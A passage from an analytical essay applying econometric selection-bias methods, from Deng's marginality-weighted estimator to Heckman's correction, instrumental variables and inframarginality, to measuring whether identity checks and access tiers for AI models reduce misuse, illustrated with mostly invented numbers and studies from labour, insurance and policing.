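A simple remedy is to average separately over the cells that lost users and the cells that gained them, so that all the weights within each average have the same sign. In the invented two-group example, the provider would report −0.02 for the kind of people the tier repelled and −0.01 for the kind it attracted. Separate figures are also more useful than a combined one, since a provider might respond to each differently.

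Even an average with no negative weights may represent few people. Poirier and Słoczyński measure this by the size of the largest group whose average effect is guaranteed to equal the estimate. In the larger invented example, the two types that lost users contain 910,000 people, but malicious users were three times as likely as ordinary users to leave because of the policy. A group that matches the estimate's weights can therefore include all 10,000 malicious users but only a third of the ordinary ones, for a total of 310,000 people, or 34% of the 910,000. The calculation needs no data on harm, so a provider could do it before classifying any sessions.

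Separate averages do not help when a policy attracts some people in a cell and drives away others. Suppose a tier attracts 200 penetration testers while its face scan drives away 200 others. The net change in participation is zero, so Deng's estimator gives the cell no weight, even though the policy changed the decisions of 400 people.

In *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection*, Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues (2024) account for people entering and leaving the sample by grouping them according to whether researchers observe them before a policy, and whether they would observe them afterwards with and without it. In one application, a study of working from home, some employees would quit unless the firm allowed it. They correspond to users who stay only because of an access policy.

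Rathnayake and colleagues mainly estimate the effect on people who would appear in the data under either policy, which here means existing users who would stay regardless. If the policy only draws people in or only drives them away, researchers can calculate what share of the observed users belongs to this group, which narrows the range of possible effects. If it does both, they can still calculate a range, but it is wider and requires a stronger assumption about how people came to be subject to the policy. The paper also describes an intermediate case in which the direction may differ between groups with different recorded traits. That seems the most realistic case for an access tier, though it still assumes that the tier doesn't draw in some penetration testers and drive away others with the same recorded traits. The method also needs a comparison group that is not subject to the policy,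 which a provider doesn't have if it changes its rules for everyone at once.

### Both periods must contain comparable people

Deng's estimator attributes the whole change in each cell's participation to the policy. This makes sense only if the same kinds of people could have used the model in both periods, even though the policy is supposed to change which of them did.

The population of internet users can change quickly. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) gives the example of a study of the file-sharing service Napster that used US household surveys from 1996 to 2002. Early internet users tended to be younger, richer and more educated than those who came online later, and the later group included more households that were unwilling to pay much for recorded music. A researcher who ignored this would blame Napster for a fall in average music spending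 that was partly due to the change in who was online.

Growth in the number of people interested in an AI model can distort the marginality-weighted effect even more, because it changes the weights. Suppose that in the larger invented example a popular new release raises the number of eligible ordinary people from 900,000 to 1,200,000 just as the policy starts. At the new participation probability of 40%, the model has 480,000 ordinary users, 30,000 more than before, although the policy made each person less likely to use it. If the provider calculates its weights from the numbers of active users, its estimate is −3,000 / (30,000 + 18,000 − 3,000), or about −0.07. The true effect, calculated with the enlarged population in both periods, is −3,000 / (−120,000 + 18,000 − 3,000), or about +0.03. The estimate has the wrong sign even though the provider knows every user's type and neither the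 policy nor anyone's response to it has changed.

Sant'Anna and Xu test for changes in composition by comparing two estimates of a policy's effect. One allows the population's recorded traits to change between periods, and the other assumes they do not. A large gap between the estimates is evidence that the change matters. The estimate that allows for change is less precise, because researchers can no longer pool data on people's traits from both periods. When Sant'Anna and Xu applied the test to a study of corruption after a 2008 tariff cut between South Africa and Mozambique, they found no significant evidence that such changes mattered, and their estimates were similar to those in the original study.

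The test would give a provider limited help. Like the method of Rathnayake and colleagues, it needs a comparison group not subject to the policy. It can also adjust only for recorded traits. If a widely shared guide to misusing the model attracted many new malicious users with ordinary-looking accounts, the recorded mix of countries and subscriptions might hardly change.

People can also respond to a policy before it starts. The Belgian government announced its exemption in October 2015, and some firms postponed hiring until January to qualify. Deng and colleagues therefore leave out the last quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. If a provider announces an identity check in advance, some people may rush to finish their work or open spare accounts, and others may wait to join until a tier opens. Leaving out the weeks around the launch would remove some of this distortion, but not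 the part caused by spare accounts that stay in use.

### Worse behaviour with less harm

Even if every assumption held and a provider knew the marginality-weighted effect exactly, it would still not know whether the policy had reduced harm. The estimand is a change in harm per user, so it excludes the harm that stops when a malicious user leaves.

In the larger invented example, the effect is +0.04 and total harm falls by 4,000 sessions a month. The effect depends on how much more harm each malicious user does than before, but not on how much they did before. The table below varies that earlier amount and keeps everything else the same.

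| Malicious users' monthly harm per user (invented) | Marginality-weighted effect | Total harmful sessions per month | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | +0.04 | 0 → 2,000 | +2,000 |
| 2 → 3 | +0.04 | 10,000 → 6,000 | −4,000 |
| 20 → 21 | +0.04 | 100,000 → 42,000 | −58,000 |

An effect of +0.04 is therefore compatible with both a policy that creates a small problem and one that removes more than half of a large problem. Multiplying the effect by the change in the number of users (0.04 × −75,000) gives −3,000, which is only the interaction term in the three-part split of total harm, not the full change in harm.

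This is much less of a drawback in Deng's own setting. An official may reasonably care about the wages of new employees without wanting to add up all wages, and hiring subsidies are not meant to eliminate low-paying firms, whereas identity checks are meant to keep some users out.

The estimand is more informative about a tier that only attracts people, if the provider wants to know whether relaxed safeguards make those people more harmful. In the first invented example, the number of security professionals using the model rises from 200 to 600, and their harm per user rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The marginality-weighted effect for this group is +0.05, which correctly describes the change in behaviour. Their total harm rises from 10 to 60 sessions a month. Multiplying the effect by the 400 newcomers accounts for 20 of the 50 additional sessions. Another 10 come from the changed behaviour of the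 original 200 users, and the newcomers would have added the other 20 even under the old safeguards.

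## How harmful are the people who enter or leave

To judge whether an identity check reduces harm, a provider needs to know how much harm people were doing before the check drove them away. This is the marginal harm rate, the average harm done through the model by people who enter or leave because of a policy. It is a level of harm, unlike Deng's marginality-weighted effect, which is the change in harm per user between two policies.

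Someone who doesn't use a model does no harm through it, so the harm a user does through the model can be compared with zero. If a user who ran two harmful sessions a month leaves, harm through the model falls by two sessions a month. Deng's most serious objection to studying marginal firms is that nobody can observe their outcomes without the subsidy, since a firm with no employees has no wage to compare with the one it later pays. That objection doesn't apply to the total harm done through a model. It is still unknown, however, which people left or joined because of the policy. The zero also covers only this model, and some harm may move elsewhere (displaced harm).

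Three versions of the invented example had the same marginality-weighted effect, +0.04, but the marginal harm rate of the people who left was 0 in one version, 0.065 in another and 0.65 in the third.

### Change in harm divided by change in users

The simplest estimate needs only two totals from each period:

marginal harm rate ≈ change in total harm / change in number of users

In the larger invented example, this estimate is −4,000 / −75,000, or 0.053 harmful sessions per user per month. The 93,000 people who actually left had run 6,000 harmful sessions a month, or 0.065 each, while the average user under the old policy ran 0.020. The estimate is correctly above the average user's rate, but it is about a sixth below the leavers' actual rate.

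The error has two sources. The change in total harm is the participation effect plus the behaviour effect:

change in total harm = Σ n × (p1 − p0) × y0 + Σ n × p1 × (y1 − y0)

Dividing both parts by the change in users gives 0.080 − 0.027 = 0.053. The 0.080 is too high because 18,000 harmless defenders joined, which reduced the net loss of users without changing the amount of harm removed by those who left. The −0.027 comes from malicious users who stayed and did more harm under the relaxed safeguards. The two errors happen to offset each other here. If the tier had attracted 50,000 harmless defenders instead, the estimate would be 4,000/43,000, or 0.093, even though the same people left.

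The simple estimate is correct if people move in only one direction, those who stay behave as before, and nothing else changes either total. It is still correct when people move in both directions if entrants and leavers are equally harmful, but a provider that opens a tier for defenders presumably hopes they differ. An impossible estimate shows that one of these conditions has failed. For example, when malicious users go from 0 sessions to 1, the estimate is −0.027, but the number of harmful sessions can't be negative. A plausible estimate, such as the 0.053, does not show that the conditions hold.

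### What leavers did before they left

A provider can often improve on this ratio by using its logs to average the earlier harm from accounts that went inactive when the check began. With perfect monitoring, this gives 0.065 in the invented example. The defenders who joined and the later behaviour of those who stayed don't affect this average.

Some of these people would have left anyway, because they finished a project or preferred a competitor. A comparison group that didn't face the check shows how many such departures to expect and how harmful the people who leave this way are. In a separate invented example, a provider introduces a check for one of two similar groups of 100,000 users.

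| Group (invented) | Accounts that stopped | Their earlier harmful sessions per month | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faced the check | 25,000 | 1,500 | 0.060 |
| Did not face the check | 10,000 | 200 | 0.020 |
| Difference, attributed to the check | 15,000 | 1,300 | 0.087 |

The marginal harm rate, meaning the rate among people who stopped because of the check, is 0.087. The average over everyone who stopped is only 0.060 because it includes people who would have left anyway. Subtracting those people to get the marginal rate assumes that anyone who would have left without the check also leaves with it. That is reasonable if the alternative is no check, but not if the alternative is to suspend every flagged account, since the check then lets some people stay.

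Past conduct is also an imperfect guide to what the people who leave would have done next. Someone who gives up at the identity prompt may have a clean record but have been planning a first attack. The comparison group helps here too, because it shows how much harm users with similar records go on to do when they face no identity check.

Entrants have no earlier record, but the provider can apply the same subtraction to new accounts, comparing their number and the harm they do with and without the tier. The difference in harm measures what entrants do under the relaxed safeguards, which is the figure needed to calculate the change in total harm.

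### The cost of a marginal insurance customer

Health economists have studied a very similar problem, because an insurer's costs depend on who buys its insurance. *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices* (Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen, 2010) uses data from the aluminium producer Alcoa, which offered its staff a choice of health plans in 2004. The two most popular plans differed mainly in how much a family had to pay before the insurance began to contribute.

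Head office designed the plans, but the heads of about forty business units chose how much extra their employees would pay for the more generous one. The extra premium was one of six amounts, from $384 to $659 a year, so an accountant in the packaging business could pay more than one in the metals business for identical insurance. The study covers 3,779 salaried employees with family coverage.

The cost of a marginal customer is the change in total cost divided by the change in the number of customers. The simple estimate of the marginal harm rate is calculated the same way.

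| Extra premium | Employees | Share choosing the generous plan | Average extra cost to the insurer per buyer | Extra cost per employee offered the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $384 | 2,939 | 67% | $451 | $302 |
| $495 | 526 | 64% | $459 | $294 |

The higher price lowers the cost per employee by about $9 and the share of buyers by 3 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a cost of about $300 per lost buyer, but this is very approximate because the shares are rounded. Einav and colleagues fit straight lines to the data from all six prices and find that a $100 increase in price reduces the share of buyers by 7 percentage points and raises the average cost of the remaining buyers by about $16. They estimate that competing insurers would break even at a price of $463, where the marginal buyer costs $138 less than the average one.

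The people who leave when the price rises cost less than average, so the average cost rises even as the total cost falls. A misuse rate can likewise rise while harm falls.

The design works because the price of the insurance varies while the cover stays the same. More generous cover may lead people to visit the doctor more often, so if cover varied too, differences in average cost could reflect that change in behavior. With cover fixed, they must reflect who bought the plan, provided the groups offered each price were similar to begin with. To copy this design, an AI provider would keep its safeguards fixed and vary only how hard it is to get access.

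However, an identity check differs somewhat from a price, because someone who has shown a passport may behave more carefully afterwards. Varying the waiting time or the amount of paperwork among people who all have to identify themselves would be more like varying a price.

The Alcoa data also show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Einav and colleagues exclude hourly workers because those who faced different prices also differed in other ways. A provider would have the same problem if it introduced checks first in the countries with the most misuse. Even among salaried staff, more than three-quarters faced the lowest price, and only seven faced a price of $489.

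### The marginal child

Gruber, Levine and Staiger (1999), in *Abortion Legalization and Child Living Circumstances*, studied whether the children who would have been born if abortion had remained illegal in the United States would have grown up in worse circumstances than the average child. Alcoa's insurer had records of the people who chose the cheaper plan, but these children were never born, so their characteristics had to be estimated.

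Five states legalized abortion around 1970, and Roe v. Wade extended legalization to the rest of the country in 1973. Births fell in those five states relative to the others, and the gap later closed. The study compares these changes in the birth rate with changes in children's average circumstances. Suppose each 1% fall in births lowers the child poverty rate by 0.5%. The number of poor children then falls by about 1.5%, so the 1% of children who were not born would have made up about 1.5% of poor children. The marginal child would therefore have been about 50% more likely than average to be poor.

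Gruber and colleagues found that the marginal child would have been 40–60% more likely to live with a single parent, live in poverty, receive welfare or die as an infant. An earlier version, Gruber, Levine and Staiger (1997), gave a wider range, from 35% for infant death to 70% for living with a single parent. It also used the difference to estimate that legalization had saved more than $14 billion in welfare spending through 1994.

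If a small tightening of a check removes 1% of users and lowers the misuse rate by 2%, total harm falls by about 3%. The users who left were then three times as harmful as the average user, but only if the remaining users behave as before.

*Abortion and Selection* (Ananat, Gruber and colleagues, 2009), by the three economists who did the original study and a new co-author, identifies a weakness in that study. After 1973, birth rates converged while abortion rates remained higher in the early states, so pregnancies must have become more common there. In the paper's model, easier access to abortion leads some women who would otherwise have avoided pregnancy to become pregnant, because they can wait to decide whether to give birth until they know more about their circumstances. Some of these pregnancies end in births, so the mix of children can change while the number of births stays the same.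 The 1999 equation can detect a change in the mix only if the number of births changes.

An access tier that attracts some people and repels others poses the same difficulty. Ananat and colleagues address it by estimating separate effects for the number of pregnancies per woman and the share that end in birth. The nearest equivalent for a provider is to estimate separate effects for the number of applications and the share it approves. The number of approved users could stay steady even during a surge of worse applicants if reviewing became stricter at the same time.

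### Using several levels of access to trace a curve

A single policy change gives only the average harm rate of the people who entered or left. Several levels of strictness would show how the marginal harm rate changes as a check becomes more demanding, much as Alcoa's six prices trace a cost curve. In a hypothetical example, a provider applies four levels of checking to comparable populations with the same safeguards. For simplicity, each stricter check only drives people away and does not change the behaviour of those who remain.

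| Check (invented) | Active users | Harmful sessions per month | Misuse rate | Marginal harm rate of those lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 491,000 | 10,000 | 0.0204 | |
| Phone number | 470,000 | 7,900 | 0.0168 | 0.10 |
| Photo ID | 430,000 | 5,900 | 0.0137 | 0.05 |
| Photo ID and face scan | 380,000 | 5,400 | 0.0142 | 0.01 |

The provider loses 10 users for each harmful session prevented by the phone number requirement, 20 for the photo ID and 100 for the face scan. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would give 24 users per session and hide how many more users the last step loses for each session it prevents. Whether 100 lost users is too many depends on how serious the harmful sessions are and what the users lose. The misuse rate doesn't help with that decision because it rises at the last step even though total harm still falls.

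Existing tiers do not provide such a curve. Anthropic's Red Team Access has a stricter check than its Defense Access but also allows more dangerous work, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the check from the effect of the safeguards. A provider would also have to be careful about extrapolating beyond the levels it had tried. Einav and colleagues estimate that the most efficient price at Alcoa was $264, well below any price the company charged, but this estimate assumes that the lines stay straight at prices that low.

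### Why low misuse among verified users does not mean the gate is too strict

Relaxing a provider's requirements would admit a different kind of applicant from its current users, many of whom were never close to being rejected. So even if only 0.3% of verified users misuse a model, that average doesn't show that the people being turned away are harmless or that the provider should relax its requirements.

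In a hypothetical programme, reviewers approve anyone with less than a 5% chance of misusing the model, and they estimate that chance correctly.

| Applicants (invented) | Chance of misuse | Decision | Expected misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 0.1% | Approved | 9.5 |
| 500 | 4% | Approved | 20 |
| 1,000 | 8% | Rejected | 80 if approved |

About 30 of the 10,000 approved users (0.3%) misuse the model. If the provider raised its limit to 10%, it would admit the last group, and the number of misusers would rise to about 110. If the newcomers misused the model at the same rate as the approved users, the number would rise by only three.

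Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, best known from research on discrimination. An outcome test compares how often decisions about different groups turn out well, such as how often police searches find drugs or weapons. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this test misleads. Officers search anyone who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. The test suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same standard to everyone.

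The problem also occurs in practice. Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, searches found contraband on 16% of the black drivers searched and 13% of the white drivers, which seems to suggest that officers searched white drivers on weaker evidence. The researchers' model indicates the opposite, that officers searched black drivers when the chance of contraband reached an estimated 6% and white drivers when it reached 9%. The model assumes a general shape for the distribution of risk among drivers, and Simoiu and colleagues say they cannot be sure whether the model or the comparison of success rates is right about Raleigh. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes that comparison, known as the outcome test, as one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, despite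 its well-known limitations.

A provider can make the same mistake when it compares misuse among verified individuals and verified organizations. Organizations may have a lower rate because a larger share of them are obviously safe, even if the provider didn't hold them to a stricter standard. The applicants whom reviewers only just approved are a better guide to how people admitted by slightly looser checks would behave.

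A low rate may even result from an effective identity check. If having to show a passport deters malicious people from applying, they appear in neither the approved nor the rejected group.

### Marginal attackers in risk models

Policymakers often want an estimate of harm before a model's release, when there are no logs to analyse. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to express different companies' danger thresholds in common units. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply three quantities:

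expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, treating the model as if anyone could use it. They assume a number of additional attacks it would enable and a success rate for those attacks. Three of their ten attack types illustrate the method.

| Type of attack | Additional attempts per year | Success rate of existing attempts | Success rate of additional attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
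|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 10% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 50% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organizations through unknown flaws | 125 | 20% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |

The last row shows why marginal attempts need their own success rate. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to tempt less skilled people into attacks that only experts now try, and they expect most of these newcomers to fail. Applying the experts' 20% success rate to them would raise the added harm from about $60 million to $1.25 billion. A marginal harm rate can be above or below the average, and its definition doesn't determine which. The newcomers in this row are less dangerous than the experts already attempting these attacks, while the leavers in the larger invented example are more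 harmful than the average user.

The calculation applies the new success rates only to additional attempts, so it leaves out a behaviour effect. If the 80 million phishing attempts already made each year also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, they would add another $16 billion.

All ten types together add $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from each class of attacker by an exposure scalar, which is the harm under a given form of access relative to public access. The scalar is 1 for public access and 2 for freely downloadable models. For trusted access, where users must pass a check, it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for national governments, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers. Applying the trusted-access scalars reduces the total to $0.32 billion.

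The scalars are the researchers' own guesses, as they state plainly. They therefore also ask how low exposure would have to be. Their benchmark is $1 billion, borrowed from a California law that uses that amount of damage in its definition of catastrophic risk:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

To meet the benchmark taken from the law, harm under trusted access would have to be at most about 1.5% of harm under public access. The benchmark is only a reference point, because the law's figure refers to a single incident and the model adds up a year of mostly small ones. The 1.5% target also depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. At the ends of the plausible range, the target would be 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion and 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. The model also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Counting that help would lower the added harm and make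 the target easier to meet.

The 1.5% target is a share of harm, so a provider could lose nearly all its users without reaching it. In the larger invented example, the policy leaves 85% of the users and 60% of the harm, so its exposure scalar is 0.60, about 40 times the target. If each remaining malicious user runs three sessions a month, the provider can keep only 49 of the original 5,000 malicious users to meet the target, but the policy keeps 2,000.

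In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to predict who would give up instead of assuming a single number. Their model covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers record how long it takes them to get harmful requests past the safeguards. A separate team tries to evade the identity check to measure how long a banned user would need to open a new account. The developer adds this time to the effort an attack would require and compares the total with expert estimates of how long novices would persist.

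Time plays the same role here as the premium did at Alcoa. A marginal leaver is someone who would have spent three weeks on an attack but won't spend five. The model also subtracts the harm novices would do if the assistant did not exist, leaving only the harm the assistant adds. Its predictions depend on testers' times and experts' judgement, but once a check is in place, the developer can compare those predictions with the number and past conduct of the people who leave.

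## What standard selection corrections estimate instead

Economists have corrected for selection bias since the 1970s, and an analyst with a usage log would probably try one of their standard methods before Deng's estimator. Deng argues that these methods cannot isolate the effect of a policy that also determines whose outcomes appear in the data. Most of them recover a well-defined effect, but often for a group or comparison that has little to do with the provider's question. Hoshino, Shinoda and Otsu (2026) similarly object in *Treatment Effect Identification under Selection on Potential Outcomes* that each standard approach "changes the question".

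The larger invented example is a convenient test of standard selection corrections because the right answers are known. Its policy cuts the number of malicious users from 5,000 to 2,000 and raises the number of harmful sessions per malicious user from 2 a month to 3. Ordinary users and defenders do no harm under either policy.

### Weighting and matching

Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to participants of types that are less likely to take part. If 20% of eligible people of one type use the model, each of those users counts as five eligible people.

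Under the old policy in the invented example, the 5,000 malicious users represent all 10,000 malicious people. If everyone eligible used the model, those 10,000 people would run 20,000 harmful sessions a month, or 0.02 per eligible person. Under the new policy, 2,000 malicious users represent the same 10,000 people, who would run 30,000 harmful sessions a month, or 0.03 per eligible person. The difference, +0.01, is the average effect on everyone eligible. Deng proves that the method recovers this average whenever the recorded traits account for who takes part.

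That answer is of little use to a provider because both averages describe what would happen if everyone eligible used the model, which an identity check isn't meant to bring about. To calculate the weights, the provider also needs to know how many people of each type stay away, and usage logs don't record that.

Lenders have a similar problem because they only learn whether the applicants they accept repay. *Reject Inference and Sample Selection*, a textbook chapter on consumer lending, explains that if a lender accepted few people with some recorded feature, such as a low income, it can give those few more weight. But if its staff also relied on impressions they never wrote down, accepted applicants may default more or less often than rejected applicants with identical records, and weighting by recorded features cannot correct for that. The chapter also describes a typical Vietnamese lender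 that screens out 2,500 of every 10,000 inquiries at the start, often without storing any details about them. Similarly, a person who closes the page at an identity prompt before opening an account may leave no details behind.

Doubly robust versions combine the weights with a prediction of each person's outcome, and they give the right answer if either is correct. This protects against a badly chosen formula for one of them, but not against a relevant trait that wasn't recorded, because both rely on the same recorded traits.

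Matching compares each user under one policy with a similar user under the other. Analysts often measure similarity by the estimated participation probability, since it is hard to find pairs who share dozens of traits. Deng shows that the estimate depends on which policy's probabilities they use. Matching on p0 gives the average effect on people who used the model under the old policy (+0.0102 in the invented example), while matching on p1 gives the average effect on people who use it under the new policy (+0.0048). He warns against pooling the two periods to estimate a single probability, because people decided whether to use the model under different conditions. He also expects p1 to be more practical for including people the new policy attracted, who may have no counterparts among the earlier users.

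Under an access policy, different types of people can have the same probability of using the AI model. This can't happen in Deng's model, where firms differ only in productivity and more productive firms are more likely to hire, so two firms with the same probability of hiring are the same type. In the invented example, ordinary and malicious people both had a 50% chance of using the AI model under the old policy (p0). An analyst who matched on p0 alone would treat them as interchangeable and get −0.005 instead of +0.0102. Matching on the probability under the new policy (p1) works here only because it happens to differ across the three types. It is safer to match on the recorded traits themselves, or at least on both probabilities.

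### Heckman's two-step correction

Weighting and matching assume that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to take part, which an effective identity check almost certainly makes false. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, published in *Econometrica* in 1979) proposes a correction that doesn't need this assumption. It allows unrecorded factors to affect both participation and the outcome, but the analyst has to assume the shape of those factors' distribution.

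Heckman wanted to study the wages and working hours of married women, but only women with jobs have a wage to observe. His model has one equation for who takes part and another for the outcome:

- a person takes part if Zγ + V > 0
- outcome = Xβ + U

Z and X are recorded traits, γ and β measure how much the traits matter, and V and U are the unrecorded factors. If V and U are related, participants have unusual values of U, and a simple comparison of their outcomes is biased. Heckman's formula gives the size of the bias when V and U follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with V scaled to have a variance of 1:

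average outcome among participants = Xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between U and V, σ is the standard deviation of U, φ is the height of the bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which equals the probability of participation. The value of λ is 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of taking part, 0.8 at 50% and 1.4 at 20%. It rises as participation becomes less likely because someone who takes part despite a low chance of doing so probably has an unusually strong unrecorded reason.

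The analyst first estimates each person's participation probability, converts it into λ, and adds λ to the outcome equation as another variable. The λ term absorbs the selection bias, and the rest of the equation describes the whole eligible population. An analyst who corrected the old and new averages separately would therefore be estimating +0.0100, as with inverse probability weighting. A common version includes the policy as a variable in the outcome equation and assumes it has the same effect on everyone, which poorly describes a policy that changes the behaviour of only malicious users.

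A usage log usually lacks the data for the first step, estimating the probability of being observed, because it contains only users. Heckman calls such a sample truncated, and calls a sample censored if an analyst can estimate that probability from it. A provider could still apply the method to people who applied for a tier, or to accounts that existed before a check began, since it knows which of those accounts stopped being used.

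The method also works best with an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether people take part but does not directly affect the outcome. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the exact shape of the bell curve, but suitable variables are hard to find. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, looked for one in a randomised study of Job Corps, a US residential training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Many traits in the data predicted who had a job, such as education, race and criminal history, but each could also affect wages. A provider would have a similar problem with country, occupation or payment method. A random delay in reviewing applications would be a better candidate, if it deterred some applicants without changing how the others behaved.

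Ignoring selection can also make harmless traits look dangerous. In Heckman's example, mothers may appear to earn less than other women only because having children affects which women work. Likewise, if few people in some country have an acceptable document, those who make the effort to get one may be unusually determined, for good or bad reasons. Their misuse rate could be high even if people in that country are no more inclined to misuse the model than people elsewhere.

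Of the correction's assumptions, the normal distribution probably fits misuse data worst. In the invented example, 99% of users under the old policy run no harmful sessions, and the rest run two each. Versions of the correction exist for yes-or-no outcomes such as defaulting on a loan, but they assume that a normally distributed tendency lies behind each outcome. There is little reason to think that the intention to break into computers is distributed that way. Selection doesn't always cause much bias, though. Heckman found evidence of bias in his estimates of how much women worked, but little in his estimates of their hourly wages.

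Hoshino and colleagues estimate the population average without assuming a bell curve or using an instrument. Their method allows for people choosing whether to take part based on what they stand to gain, as a malicious user presumably does. It requires two additional measurements. One must provide information about a person's hidden type without affecting participation. The other must be associated with differences in hidden type but have no direct effect on participation, the outcome or the first measurement. When Hoshino and colleagues applied the method to retirement and cognition among older Americans, the estimates changed materially with the assumptions about why people retire. A provider would need a measurement of intent that malicious users could not fake, which would itself solve most of its problems.

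### Local average treatment effects

Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist took a different approach in 1994. Their method uses an instrument, something that changes participation for reasons unrelated to how people would behave. A provider could create an instrument by choosing at random which accounts face an identity check. The estimate is then a ratio:

local average treatment effect = difference in average harm / difference in participation

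If the method's assumptions hold, the ratio estimates the average effect of participation among people whose participation depends on the instrument. For an access policy, that effect is the marginal harm rate, and the ratio is its simple estimate, 0.053 in the invented example.

That estimate differs from the leavers' true rate of 0.065 because the invented policy violates two of the method's assumptions. An instrument must affect the outcome only through participation, but the policy also relaxes the safeguards. The instrument must also move everyone's participation in the same direction, and this policy attracts defenders while other users leave.

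The result also depends on the instrument. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, point out that two economists with the same data but different valid instruments will estimate different quantities. In the invented series of ever stricter checks, the marginal harm rates fell from 0.10 to 0.01. Each rate is a local average treatment effect, and none is a better estimate than the others.

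So this method suits a provider that wants to know how harmful the people it drives away are. It can also measure a change in behaviour if the analyst defines taking part differently. Suppose a provider invites a random half of its existing users to join a tier and counts the harm that users in both halves do through any of its models. Taking part then means having relaxed safeguards, and the provider can still see harm done by people outside the tier. The ratio is the effect of relaxed safeguards on users who join because of the invitation. This estimate doesn't cover people who come to the provider only because the tier exists, the group Deng is most interested in.

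### Are policy-relevant effects already marginal?

Heckman and Vytlacil connect these averages through the marginal treatment effect. They rank people by their resistance to taking part, from 0 for the keenest to 1 for the most reluctant. If 40% of a group takes part, the people ranked at 0.4 are indifferent between taking part and staying out, and the marginal treatment effect at 0.4 is the average effect of taking part on them. Averaging the marginal treatment effect equally over all ranks gives the average effect on the whole population. Averaging it over ranks 0.4 to 0.5 gives the local average treatment effect of a check that cuts participation from 50% to 40%.

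In 2001 Heckman and Vytlacil introduced the policy-relevant treatment effect, which weights each rank by how much a particular policy changes participation at that rank. The choice of weights can change the estimate a good deal. In a simulated example in the published version of *Structural Equations*, the policy-relevant effect is 0.155, while a standard instrumental-variables estimate from the same model is 0.201.

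Defenders of the older methods therefore have a good reply to Deng. Policy-relevant effects already weight people by the change in participation, which is the central idea of his estimand. Deng acknowledges the close relationship at the end of his appendix and says that his approach differs because it doesn't need an instrument. The more important difference is in what the two methods average:

- policy-relevant effect = Σ n × (p1 − p0) × (y − 0) / Σ n × (p1 − p0)
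- marginality-weighted effect = Σ n × (p1 − p0) × (y1 − y0) / Σ n × (p1 − p0)

The policy-relevant effect and Deng's effect use the same weights. The policy-relevant effect compares participating with not participating, which counts as zero harm, so it equals the harm per user, y. Deng's effect compares the new policy with the old one among participants. In the invented example, using the harm per user under the old policy, the policy-relevant effect is −6,000 / −75,000, or 0.080, twice Deng's 0.040.

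The policy-relevant effect has only one y because Heckman and Vytlacil assume policy invariance, meaning the policy changes who takes part but not what taking part does to a given kind of person. In their example, a change in tuition fees affects who goes to college but doesn't directly affect what a degree is worth. Martinez-Iriarte and Sun make a similar assumption in their study of tuition subsidies, and they defer policies with wider effects to later work. If policy invariance holds exactly, y1 equals y0 for every type and Deng's effect is zero.

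Deng is therefore right that the standard methods don't estimate his quantity, but saying that they miss the shifting margin is an exaggeration. His argument is also stronger for wages than for misuse, because for misuse the comparison with zero makes sense and is usually more useful. Multiplying the policy-relevant effect of 0.080 by the net loss of 75,000 users gives the 6,000 sessions a month that stopped because people left.

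| Method | What it compares | Whose average it is | Result (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Two misuse rates | Different users in each period | −0.0059 |
| Inverse probability weighting; ideally, Heckman's correction | New policy with old | Everyone eligible | +0.0100 |
| Matching, averaged over old users | New policy with old | People who used the model before the policy | +0.0102 |
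| Matching, averaged over new users | New policy with old | People who use the model under the policy | +0.0048 |
| Deng's estimator | New policy with old | Types weighted by their change in participation | +0.0400 |
| Local average treatment effect ratio | Using the model with not using it | People who leave because of the policy, but only if its assumptions hold | 0.053 |
| Policy-relevant treatment effect | Using the model with not using it | Types weighted by their change in participation | 0.080 |

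All the results except the before-and-after comparison and the ratio in the sixth row assume that the provider can tell the three types apart. If it has no data on traits that distinguish them, weighting, matching and Deng's estimator all give −0.0059.

### Bounds on the effect on always-users

An analyst who doesn't trust any assumption about the leavers can settle for a range of possible effects, but must first define whose effect it is. Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, groups people by what they would do under each policy. For an identity check, the groups are always-users, who use the model with or without the check, people who leave because of the check, people who join because of it, and people who never use the model. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* state that the policy a person actually faces doesn't affect which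 group they belong to. Comparing a group's outcomes under the two policies therefore gives a causal effect.

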